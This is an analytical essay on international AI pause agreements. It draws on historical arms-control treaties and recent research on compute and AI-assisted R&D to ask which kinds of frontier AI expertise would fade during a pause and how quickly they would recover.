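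The idea resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on data centres. One of the three complained under the Plan A announcement that the scenario should have credited MAIM, since mutual compute destruction is a special case of it. MAIM relies on whatever means of sabotage rivals already have, whereas Plan A's treaty would make compute vulnerable by design.

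Both responses use force, so in the worked example they belong in the column where decay of expertise helps. They need spies, soldiers and someone to trigger them, but hardly any AI researchers. Someone would still have to judge whether a rival's project was dangerous enough to justify using force.

A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan thinks it fails because it depends on judging when a rival's AI has become too dangerous. No instrument can detect this the way radar detects missiles, so a government would have to rely on a panel of experts, who are notorious for disagreeing. A government could also use the threat of destroying chips for other purposes. If China's economy depended less on chips than America's, China might gain by triggering the destruction of both sides' chips, and American officials would foresee this before they signed.

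The critic also objects that the deal has no procedure for settling a dispute before anyone destroys anything. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning on the job. Chinese regulators think it is fine but American regulators want to ban it, so the two presidents shout and threaten each other until they agree on a ban. The critic points out that treaties normally exist to replace this kind of bargaining, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is supposed to do. A Plan A author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal, and that even the loose version would be better than no deal.

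Destroying chips would also not erase the skills people had gained during the agreement or the methods that had been published. Those methods would make the remaining chips far more useful than the same number had been before the agreement. Even if the balance of hardware returned to where it started, the race would restart with more knowledge.

### Leaving the agreement openly

A country can also leave a pause without cheating if the treaty allows withdrawal. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how a cap on training computation should end. None of the arms control and environmental treaties it surveys specifies conditions for ending the whole treaty. Their exit provisions mainly cover members that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its goal.

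Finke looks for conditions that reflect the real level of risk, leave states some sovereignty, are easy to verify and have worked before, in that order of importance. These aims conflict. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe to build, and developers who expect no renewal will prepare to race as the date approaches. A council of safety experts could judge the risk better, but governments might disagree with it and resent its power. Finke recommends a pause for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out what has to be true before development can safely continue. Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

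An end date would also affect how much expertise survives a pause. If companies know when the pause will end, they can justify paying a team to stay together or plan to retrain one in time. They have much less reason to do either under an open-ended pause, so more skill would probably be lost, even if no rule required it.

Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal. This is meant to let members leave in time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, gets enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. Most treaties require longer notice; four months is at the 28th percentile in a study of 86 international agreements.

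The calculation covers construction and assumes that the departing member still has people who can use its chips. If its teams needed six months to retrain, a country that gave notice on the day it spotted the outsider's building site would be free to train models in month 4 but not able to until month 6, when the outsider might already have been training for two months. The members left behind would instead want at least enough notice to get their own teams ready, which is presumably easier under the 12 months in the MIRI draft. The more skill a pause has eroded, the longer that notice would have to be, and the worse it would suit a member trying to keep ahead of an outsider.

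## What earlier treaties did to expertise

Nobody knows how long an AI team would take to recover after years without a frontier training run. But several arms agreements interrupted skilled work for years, and their history gives a rough idea of which skills fade and how fast they come back. After the nuclear test bans, the United States paid to keep its weapons experts in practice. The victors of the First World War used the Treaty of Versailles to stop Germany from training large numbers of soldiers. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 halted most battleship building to save money and preserve peace. The Iran deal of 2015 limited centrifuges but left the engineers in their jobs.

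### Test bans and the American laboratories

In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. Their stated aim was to stop radioactive contamination of the environment, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)* (2016), and did not concern weapon designers' skills.

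The American military worried about those skills anyway. In their *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that the treaty might cause "euphoria" in the West and weaken its vigilance. They also feared that the Soviet Union would abandon the treaty without warning and begin a large series of atmospheric tests. A voluntary halt to testing had recently collapsed, which the National Security Archive (2003) attributes to pressure for new tests on both sides.

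The officers supported the treaty if the United States adopted four safeguards: continuing an aggressive programme of underground tests, maintaining modern laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists, staying ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and getting better at detecting Soviet violations. The United States could do all this alone. The safeguards did not oblige the Soviet Union to do the same or let either side see inside the other's laboratories, so they were meant to maintain American expertise without trying to keep the two sides equal.

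The Joint Chiefs proposed the safeguards to win over sceptics of the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *1999 CTBT Safeguards*. President Kennedy promised them to the Senate's leaders in a letter, and the Senate then approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, as the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* recounts. Senators who distrust China could likewise demand well-funded laboratories in return for their votes on an AI pause, whatever its drafters think about expertise.

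Underground testing kept the designers in practice for nearly 30 years, but the promise to stay ready for atmospheric tests weakened. President Ford reduced it to a "basic capability" in 1976 because underground tests had made atmospheric ones less important and readiness was expensive. Congress banned all spending on that readiness in 1993. According to US Department of Defense records, the Joint Chiefs' review of July 1975 to September 1976 still found test readiness adequate, but rated support for underground testing and for the laboratories only "marginally adequate". The Joint Chiefs added that the laboratories' work would become critical if underground testing stopped.

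### Stewardship without tests

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, when Congress imposed a moratorium at the end of the Cold War. *Reasons for Nuclear Testing* (Fetter, 1992) had just listed maintaining weapon scientists' skills among the reasons people gave for testing, and the United States now had to find another way to maintain those skills.

In 1993, the US Congress created the Stockpile Stewardship Program explicitly to preserve the country's "core intellectual and technical competencies" in nuclear weapons, including design and manufacturing, though this again covered only one country. President Clinton made the programme the first of six conditions for his support of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which would ban all nuclear explosions. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and it has never entered into force, but the US moratorium on testing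 and the programme both continued. In October 2025, President Trump said he had ordered a return to testing. His energy secretary soon clarified that the tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

Congress appropriated $68.9 billion for the programme for the fiscal years 1996 to 2008, or about $5.3 billion a year, according to the Congressional Research Service. The money paid for the world's largest laser, a series of the fastest computers in existence, and a machine that takes detailed X-rays of imploding mock-ups. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test*, these facilities improved the laboratories' understanding of the physics and helped them recruit and train a new generation. Managers at Livermore and Los Alamos, the two design laboratories, said that confidence in the weapons still rested on experts' judgment.

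Opinions differ on how well those experts have kept their skills. By 2009 the secretaries of defence and energy had told the president 13 times that the weapons were safe and reliable without testing. But Robert Gates, then secretary of defence, complained of "a serious brain drain" among veteran designers and technicians. According to a later National Academies report, most of the recent reviews rated the current workforce highly but raised concerns about its future. Barry Hannah, who chaired the group responsible for extending the life of a Navy warhead, wanted the laboratories to rehearse a test every year because they were not retaining many lessons of the testing era. The rehearsal would involve lowering a dummy device and its instruments into a shaft.

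Gusterson (2005) describes weapons designers searching old filing cabinets for test data from the 1950s and 1960s, and worrying that a new glue might stop an ageing weapon from working. Their job had changed from inventing weapons to maintaining them, and someone who is good at maintaining weapons may not be good at inventing them. An AI team that spent a pause maintaining and studying old models could change in the same way.

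Manufacturing skill suffered more. When the laboratories came to renew Hannah's warhead, the W76, they needed a secret material called Fogbank that nobody had made since the 1980s. The old plant had closed, few records of the process survived, and most of the people who knew it had left. Restoring production took most of a decade. Engineers followed the old process closely, but the material came out wrong until they discovered that an impurity in the original ingredients had been essential. The original workers had not known this either, so they could not have passed it on.

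The 1963 safeguards did not mention factories. The Congressional Research Service suggests that nobody saw the need, since the factories were then working hard to produce thousands of warheads. Efforts to maintain expertise tend to protect the skills that someone thought to list. For AI, a government would probably list its famous researchers and might forget the people who keep a large computing cluster running.

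### Who wanted confidence to fade

Critics on both sides of the test-ban debate expected American confidence in the weapons to decline despite all this spending. The National Academies' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) discusses this worry at length. The Heritage Foundation's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and U.S. Nuclear Disarmament* warned that doubts about quality would force the country to withdraw one untested weapon after another until it had none.

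Some supporters of a ban considered fading confidence in weapons an advantage. A government planning a surprise attack needs to be almost certain that its weapons will work, because any that fail leave enemy missiles intact. Deterrence requires much less certainty, since no enemy would gamble on every weapon failing. On this argument, a slow loss of confidence on both sides makes a surprise attack less tempting and does little harm to deterrence.

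Other supporters looked forward to disarmament. The Congressional Research Service points out that they could see stronger safeguards as a step backwards, because these would sustain the weapons laboratories indefinitely. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) argues that making disarmament as irreversible as possible means unmaking the whole system behind the weapons, including its institutions, materials and tacit knowledge. This is a case for deliberately eroding expertise, but Ritchie assumes that states have already decided to give up the weapons for good. Under most AI pause proposals, development would eventually resume.

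### Can people forget how to build a bomb?

The best evidence that such knowledge can fade comes from the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They concluded that if weapons design stopped and designers didn't pass their knowledge on to a new generation, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be "uninvented". A later state could still build them, but would have to reinvent much of the work. MacKenzie and Spinardi took no position on whether this would be desirable.

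The fuller account that MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996) draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories, mostly Los Alamos and Livermore. The interviews covered only unclassified matters, so they dealt with how designers worked rather than the details of particular weapons.

Nuclear weapons designers had computer programs of up to a million lines and some of the fastest machines in the world, but they did not trust the results alone. One said the programs explained 95% of the physics at best and sometimes only 50%. A prediction counted as pretty good if the test released within 25% of the predicted energy. Designers also relied on their judgment about which parts of a calculation to believe, which they learned from senior colleagues and from seeing their own predictions fail. One of them tried to write all of it down in a classified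 textbook and gave up. A newcomer with a relevant physics background took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. In the late 1980s, the United States had only about fifty good designers.

The history of the first bomb suggests the same. In 1942, Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct Los Alamos, thought that three experienced physicists and about three younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, mainly because practical tasks such as casting explosives without bubbles turned out to be hard.

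Later programmes knew that a bomb was possible and often had much more to go on. None of them was faster than the original.

| Programme | Start | First test | Help from earlier programmes |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | Detailed diagram and description from the spy Klaus Fuchs |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | More than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos |
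| France | 1955 | 1960 | No known attempt to copy a design |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | Shredded but legible Soviet notes on implosion |

Former Los Alamos staff on the British team could describe every component of the American bomb, but no one on the team knew how to make a crucible that could withstand molten plutonium. The team changed the design and filled gaps between the explosive blocks with adhesive tape. Pakistan reportedly received a complete, tested design from China and still needed several years to master it.

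MacKenzie notes several limits to this evidence. Many of the interviewees opposed a test ban and had a reason to stress how much they would lose without tests, although colleagues who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgment. Most had worked on sophisticated modern weapons, and a crude bomb might need much less skill. Nearly all the national programmes also had to produce their own uranium or plutonium, so one can't tell from their dates how long design alone would have taken. Programmes that moved on to hydrogen bombs mostly did so faster than the United States had, which suggests that tacit skill mattered less at that stage.

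Some knowledge would also survive any gap. Everyone would still know that the bomb works, which saves a new team from giving up or trying every approach at once. The nuclear power industry and firms that work with shaped explosives also keep related skills in use. Machines can replace some of the skills that are lost, but Iraq's experience suggests limits. Iraq worked on a bomb from the mid-1970s and bought furnaces, high-speed cameras and relevant software from Western companies. It still had no practical design by 1991, and a shortage of skilled people was one of the main reasons.

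The two sociologists compare tacit knowledge to friction because it slows a return to the technology, perhaps by enough for intelligence agencies to notice the work before it is finished. Advocates of engineered decay hope for almost exactly this in AI. But the sociologists think the knowledge might vanish after a gap of about two generations. After a ten-year AI pause, most of the people who had trained frontier models would still be of working age, and a veteran should need less time to recover their skills than a newcomer needs to learn them.

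Their most worrying finding for any long halt is that staff came to trust computer predictions more during the moratorium that began in 1958, especially after some senior designers had left. When testing resumed, staff discovered that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected one ingredient, which cast doubt on many weapons already in service. In 1993, a senior figure at Los Alamos predicted that there would never be a shortage of people willing to vouch for untested weapons.

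Often the only way to find out whether a team can still do the work is to have it do the work, which the treaty forbids. A government might keep its AI teams together for ten years and wrongly believe that they could restart at once. If its rival believed this too, the threat to restart would deter the rival until the government had to carry it out, and then it would fail.

### Versailles and the army of leaders

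The 1919 Treaty of Versailles went further than any other major treaty in trying to stop a country from passing on military skill. It limited the German army to 100,000 men, at most 4,000 of them officers. It also dissolved the General Staff, which had planned Germany's wars and trained its best commanders, and banned tanks, military aircraft, submarines and poison gas.

The Treaty of Versailles used its rules on service to restrict military training in Germany. Germany had to abolish conscription, enlist soldiers for 12 years and keep new officers for 25. These long terms were meant to prevent a repeat of what Prussia had done a century earlier, when it got around Napoleon's limit on its army by training men briefly and sending them home as a reserve. The treaty also closed most military schools and forbade universities, veterans' associations and shooting clubs to concern themselves with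 military matters. The MIRI draft's ban on teaching prohibited AI research loosely resembles that last restriction.

These rules did prevent mass training. When Hitler brought back conscription in March 1935, about a dozen year groups of German men had reached adulthood without military service. The army called these the "white" year groups and had to give many of the men short training courses as it expanded.

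The rules failed to stop the army from training leaders, and the 12-year terms of service even helped it do so. General Hans von Seeckt, who led the army until 1926, used those terms to prepare soldiers for jobs well above their rank, so that a small army could become the cadre of a large one. The treaty capped the number of officers but not of sergeants and corporals, and the army had a great many of the latter. Former General Staff officers continued their work in a new body with a harmless-sounding name, the Troop Office. Soon after the war, Seeckt had several hundred officers study its lessons, and the army rewrote its doctrine around their findings.

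Germany went abroad to practice with weapons forbidden by the Treaty of Versailles. The Soviet Union had not signed the treaty and wanted German expertise for its own army. It hosted a flying school at Lipetsk from 1925, a tank school near Kazan and a site for testing poison gas, all of which closed in 1933. Lipetsk trained only about 120 fighter pilots and the tank school a few dozen officers, but these people could then teach others, and the test flights and exercises let designers correct their mistakes. The United States or China could evade an AI pause between them in the same way if a third country with enough chips stayed outside it.

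The German army grew from 100,000 men in early 1933 to around 100 divisions when war broke out in September 1939. It was short of experienced officers the whole time, so the Treaty of Versailles probably did delay Germany by some years. The other powers hardly used the delay. They had more than four years to respond after Hitler openly announced rearmament in 1935, which is a long time by the standards of any AI proposal, and they chose not to act for most of that time.

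Versailles is weaker evidence than it looks that a treaty can't deliberately erode expertise. It applied to one resentful country, Allied inspectors left in 1927, and men who had been junior officers in 1918 were still only about 40 when rearmament began. A treaty that both sides wanted, with inspectors who stayed, might erode expertise more effectively. Still, German officers preserved what mattered most to them without exceeding the limit of 100,000 men by much, and a laboratory director under an AI research ban could study how they did it.

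### Fourteen years without new British battleships

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the two strongest naval powers, the United States and Britain, agreed with Japan, France and Italy to scrap ships, cap their total battleship tonnage and start almost no new battleships for ten years. The London treaty of 1930 extended the break to the end of 1936. The governments wanted to save money and end a building race, not to erode shipbuilding expertise in other countries.

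Britain began building two permitted battleships, *Nelson* and *Rodney*, in December 1922 and no others for 14 years. It then laid the keels of *King George V* and *Prince of Wales* on 1 January 1937, the first day the treaties allowed, having already ordered their guns. Finke expects AI developers to make similar preparations when an agreement has a fixed end date.

Designers and shipyards had stayed fairly busy in the meantime with cruisers, aircraft carriers and the modernisation of old battleships, but the specialised suppliers had not. Before the First World War, five British firms made heavy armour and three made turrets for the largest naval guns. By the mid-1930s, mergers and closures had left three armour makers and one turret maker. In 1938, the Royal Navy had to order more than 10,000 tons of armour from Czechoslovakia, shortly before Germany took over the country. Britain's last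 battleship, *Vanguard*, begun in 1941, carried turrets made during the First World War because new ones would have taken too long to build.

*King George V* took almost four years to complete, while *Queen Elizabeth*, begun in 1912, took a little over two. The difference isn't good evidence of lost skill, because *Nelson* had taken nearly five years when British industry was still fresh from wartime building. Ships had become more complicated, and peacetime budgets slowed the work. When *Prince of Wales* fought the *Bismarck* in May 1941, its guns repeatedly broke down, which may reflect designers who were out of practice, a ship rushed into service, or a new and intricate four-gun turret.

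The suppliers also shrank for reasons other than the treaties. The Depression cut naval budgets, and until 1932 British governments told the armed forces to assume there would be no major war for ten years. Britain would have ordered more armour without the treaties, but nobody can say how much more.

The United States and Japan had taken the same break, and both started new battleships before the end of 1937. Japan's *Yamato*, finished in December 1941, was the largest battleship ever built. So 14 or 15 years without practice did not stop Britain, the United States or Japan from designing a competitive ship. Britain did run short of plant and the skilled workers who went with it, much as happened with Fogbank. If AI resembles battleships, a long pause would harm researchers' ability less than it would harm the chip plants and data-centre suppliers they rely on. A hardwired pause that kept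 those suppliers busy with inference chips would reduce the harm to them.

### The year that the Iran deal bought

The one-year target in the Iran deal was the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the deal, Iran could have done so in two or three months. The negotiators did not count the additional time needed to build a working weapon.

The 2015 nuclear deal kept Iran about a year away from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb, mostly by limiting its equipment and material. Iran cut its operating centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) to about 5,000 of its oldest type, put the rest in monitored storage and gave up nearly all its enriched uranium. The deal also restricted learning. For about a decade, Iran could test only a few advanced centrifuge models with uranium, and only in small numbers. A separate section banned work that could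 help in designing a bomb, such as computer simulations of a nuclear explosion or explosively driven neutron sources.

The 2015 nuclear deal did not require Iran to dismiss or disperse any of its nuclear experts. The underground plant at Fordow became a research centre, and Iranian engineers kept running centrifuges every day. The negotiators seem to have wanted to stop Iran from gaining more expertise rather than to erode what it already had.

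Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, after the United States left the deal in May 2018. It installed large numbers of advanced centrifuges and by April 2021 was enriching uranium to 60%, against a maximum of about 20% before the deal. That year, Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and European negotiators argued that returning to the deal could not remove the knowledge Iran had gained. Its engineers would still know how to build and run the centrifuges even if Iran dismantled them and shipped out the uranium. By early 2022, American officials expected the breakout time to be well short of a year even if a revived deal restored the old limits. In 2024, they estimated that the actual breakout time was one or two weeks.

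This is good evidence for restricting research early, since a rule can keep people from learning something much more easily than it can make them unlearn it. It is poor evidence for deliberately eroding existing expertise, because an AI agreement reached in 2027 would come when people already have the knowledge, as they did in Iran in 2021. The original limits also worked for as long as the main parties kept to them, so the case could equally show that leaving an agreement is a bad way to contain expertise.

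Israel has tried to remove Iranian expertise by force. Its attacks in June 2025 killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists, and earlier assassinations had killed several others. Nobody outside Iran can say with confidence how far the killings set the programme back. The deal was over by 2026. United Nations sanctions had returned in September 2025, and in October the Security Council resolution behind the deal expired as scheduled and Iran declared itself free of all the limits.

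### Decay, neglect and upkeep compared

| Case | Intended effect on skills | What faded | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test bans | Preserve them (US safeguards) | Some manufacturing skill and experience of full tests | Most of a decade for Fogbank; unknown for full tests |
| Versailles | Stop them from spreading | Mass training, but not leadership | About six years to a mass army |
| Naval treaties | None | British armour and turret capacity | Four years to a first ship, with later shortages |
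| Iran deal | Prevent new learning | Little that outsiders could see | About two years to pass the pre-deal level of enrichment |

The clearest losses came from neglect. People forgot how to make Fogbank, and two of three turret makers disappeared, because nobody was trying to keep them. The one serious attempt to make a country's skills fade had a determined opponent inside that country who knew which skills to save. This fits the worry that an AI pause would erode expertise most on the side that wasn't planning to cheat.

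Deliberate upkeep did better. Billions of dollars a year kept two nuclear weapons laboratories staffed for decades. The laboratories still lost skills that nobody had listed, and they have not had to demonstrate in a nuclear test that the rest survived. Upkeep also gave the laboratories' supporters bargaining power whenever a treaty came before the Senate, as critics of weaponless deterrence would have expected.

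In all four cases, recovery seems to have depended at least as much on facilities and equipment as on what people remembered. Germany needed factories and barracks, Britain needed armour mills, and the United States had to build a new Fogbank plant. Iran, which had kept its centrifuges in storage, recovered quickly. An AI pause that left the data centres standing would resemble Iran's case more than Britain's.

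Four cases are too few to support a general rule about how treaties affect expertise. They are famous partly because something went wrong, and historians would have much less to study if skills had faded quietly on both sides of a treaty. South Africa, which built nuclear weapons and then gave them up, might support a different conclusion. Money, politics and technical change also affected the outcome in every case. Versailles shows that limits on numbers can coexist with excellent training, but one case cannot show how often deliberate attempts to erode expertise would fail.

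None of these treaties required two rivals of similar strength to let the same expertise fade and check that the other had done so, or to keep their expertise equal, yet this is the case that would matter most for AI. The naval treaties fixed ratios of ships, and the test bans left each country to look after its own laboratories. Both proposals for an AI pause would therefore require something that these governments never attempted.

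## Which AI know-how would fade and which would not

The earlier treaties affected some skills far more than others, and an AI pause probably would too. Nobody seems to have measured how fast an AI team loses skill when it stops practising, so the judgments below are inferences from how people acquire each kind of know-how and what they need to use it.

| Know-how | Would it fade in a ten-year pause? | What would make it fade |
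|---|---|---|
| Published methods | No | Nothing practical |
| Private code and experiment records | Not while someone keeps the files | Deleting every copy and dispersing the people who remember the contents |
| Judgment about what works at scale | Partly, and it would also go out of date | A cap on large experiments |
| Running very large training jobs | Probably | A cap on large training runs |
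| Chip design and manufacture | Only if the work stops | Closing much of the chip industry |
| Skill held in AI models | No | Deleting the weights, including copies the developer doesn't control |

### Published methods and private records

Published methods would outlast a ban on teaching them, but the public record has become less complete. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, model size, amount of data or training time for several of their largest systems, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Someone working only from published papers would start some way behind the 2026 frontier.

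The size of the gap depends on how much private methods improve performance. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It separated the effects of training computation, progress shared across the field, and each developer's own advantage. At the frontier, computation explained 80–90% of the differences in performance. Private methods mattered much more for small models. The paper estimates that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its computation as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as much.

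If that is right, losing its private methods would barely affect a state with plenty of chips but would seriously hinder a covert project that had to economise on chips. The results come mainly from one benchmark, though, and the data end in early 2025.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, studied Anthropic's rate of progress in autumn 2026. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that publishing it would risk "handing out a roadmap", as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. He also admitted that the information was commercially sensitive, so his judgment is not neutral.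 But if a document could speed up a competitor, at least part of Anthropic's advantage is secret information that can be written down, rather than tacit skill. Written secrets don't fade in storage, so a treaty meant to erase them would have to order their deletion, and former staff could still reconstruct the main points from memory.

### Inventing methods with few chips

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the innovations it studied. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, listed 36 innovations used in pretraining Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computation and hardware the experiments in the paper introducing each one had used. A cap equal to the computation used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would also have allowed about half of them.

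The transformer is on the list. Its inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight older chips, together less than a tenth as fast as a single H100. A quarter of the innovations needed hardly any computation, because they performed the same arithmetic more efficiently and could be checked without training a whole model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware briefly. ZeRO, a technique for spreading training across many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

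Excluding innovations that used almost no computation, the computation used for experiments grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the amount of hardware by a factor of about 2.1. If that continues, developing a typical innovation in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s, which inspectors would be much more likely to find.

Barnett concludes that caps on computing power alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. He leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and everything companies kept secret, so the innovations he studied took more computing power than he counted. But researchers with fewer chips could have used them more carefully. He also counts every innovation equally, regardless of how much it contributed.

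Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to measure how much individual methods contributed to training efficiency. By an earlier estimate, better methods made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team changed or removed parts of small models to see how much each part helped. Even after adding figures from other studies, they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale.

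They then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of language model, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023 gives these gains:

| Change in method | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---:|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× |
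| Better balance between model size and amount of training data | 3.7× |
| Other improvements, which help about equally at every scale | 2.6× |
| All together | about 3,360× |

The gains multiply, so the team compares their logarithms. On that measure, the first two changes account for 88% of the total. The extrapolation is very long, because the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out the reinforcement learning behind more recent reasoning models.

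The transformer shows how both Barnett and Gundlach et al. can be right. A few people could invent it on one machine, but most of its value appeared only when others used it to train much larger models.

A limit on chips would therefore affect the two skills differently. Researchers could keep practising invention on clusters too small for anyone to find, so that skill would fade only if they obeyed a research ban. The chip limit alone would stop them from learning which inventions work at scale. Gundlach and colleagues think some methods might make small models worse and large ones better. A covert team with a small cluster would probably discard such a method after the first test.

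A pause could also change what people invent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were getting more computation. Barnett thinks strong caps on computation could push researchers towards methods that need less of it. After ten years under a cap, the best remaining researchers might be unusually good at getting a lot out of a few chips, which would make them especially valuable to a covert project.

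Some evidence already suggests that small models can improve quickly. Mertens and colleagues found that, among major developers, the computation needed for a modest score on their benchmark fell 50-fold in about two years. That figure covers only the small model's own training and excludes the computation behind any larger model it was distilled from. Most pause proposals would leave larger models available for distillation.

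### Large training runs and chip plants

In a large training run, thousands of chips have to work on one calculation for weeks or months, and engineers have to notice when it is going wrong and decide what to do. They learn to do this mostly by working on large runs, which a cap on training would prevent.

Some of the skill would survive in data centres that serve existing models, where chips still fail and networks still need maintenance. Veterans would also remember a good deal, as bomb designers did. But their knowledge would be of the chips and software of 2026, so part of it would be out of date even if they forgot nothing.

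AI systems could not yet reliably make up for lost know-how. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 35% that involved launching them and 25% that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users.

Chipmaking skill might take the longest to recover, but it is the least likely to fade by accident, because chip plants would keep making processors for phones and other products. To make it fade, governments would have to close plants that much of the economy relies on.

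Controlling access to chip design tools would be a milder way to delay a cheat. Three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, supply the main chip design software. A designer also needs a kit of technical data specific to the plant that will make the chip. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes that these firms work with inspectors so that only legitimate organisations doing permitted research can use the tools. An unauthorised team would keep its skills but find them hard to use.

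### What AI models can already do

A trained model keeps its abilities when nobody uses it, so if a country has a model that can do AI research, the country will keep that part of its expertise however long a pause lasts.

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code in May 2026, but that figure covers only programming. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains a broader measure that the company published in September. Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, meaning it could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. In more than 90% of the work, Claude at least did large parts under close direction. It was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges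 that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky.

Claude agents have also run a research project, in which Anthropic gave them an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed good experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

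Skill at choosing what to try next is harder to measure. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked various models what they would have done. In April 2026 its best model made a better suggestion than the researcher 64% of the time, up from 51% for its best model in November 2025. Anthropic had picked moments where the human choice could be improved, and another copy of Claude judged the suggestions, so the test is better evidence of the trend than of whether Claude has better judgment than a researcher.

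Other evidence suggests that full automation is not close. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Both rates had at least doubled since March, but OpenAI still describes people as central to the work.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI use. Yet Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that the company's researchers used the models mainly as assistants. IFP notes that independent tests by the research group Epoch AI had shown no recent speed-up as of August. IFP also cites a simple forecast by METR that AI would be able to do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. A ten-year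 pause starting in 2027 would end five years after that date, although the pause itself might prevent the forecast from coming true.

Human expertise also affects how much people get out of a model. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 coding sessions. People made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did for each instruction. Most of these sessions probably had nothing to do with frontier research, but if the pattern holds there too, a team that had lost its skills would get less out of the same model.

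### How much human forgetting would slow a cheat

The effect of forgetting depends on how much of a project's time is spent waiting for people. Suppose a covert project takes 12 months and spends eight of them waiting for people to do their work. If the loss of skill doubles the time people need, the project takes 20 months. If AI systems have taken over most of the work and the project waits for people for only two months, the same loss extends it to 14. These numbers are invented, and Anthropic's 26% can't replace them because it is a share of the work rather than the time. Even if people do little of the work, a project might still spend most of a year waiting for a few decisions that only an expert could make.

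The proposals to delete the strongest models respond to this problem. A survey of OpenAI researchers gives a rough idea of what deletion would take away. The median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. They were guessing about their normal work, not about a secret project.

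A covert team that had a model's weights would also need enough chips to run it as heavily as OpenAI's researchers do. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices. A team of 300 people working at that rate all year would use about $260 million worth. The real cost of running the models might be much lower, but the team would have to take the chips from the same hidden stock it needed for experiments and training.

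Good models could also help a small project invent better methods, but the project might still have too few chips to benefit from them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms improve capabilities only as far as the available training computation allows. If something like this is true, surviving models would make up for forgotten skills more than for missing chips.

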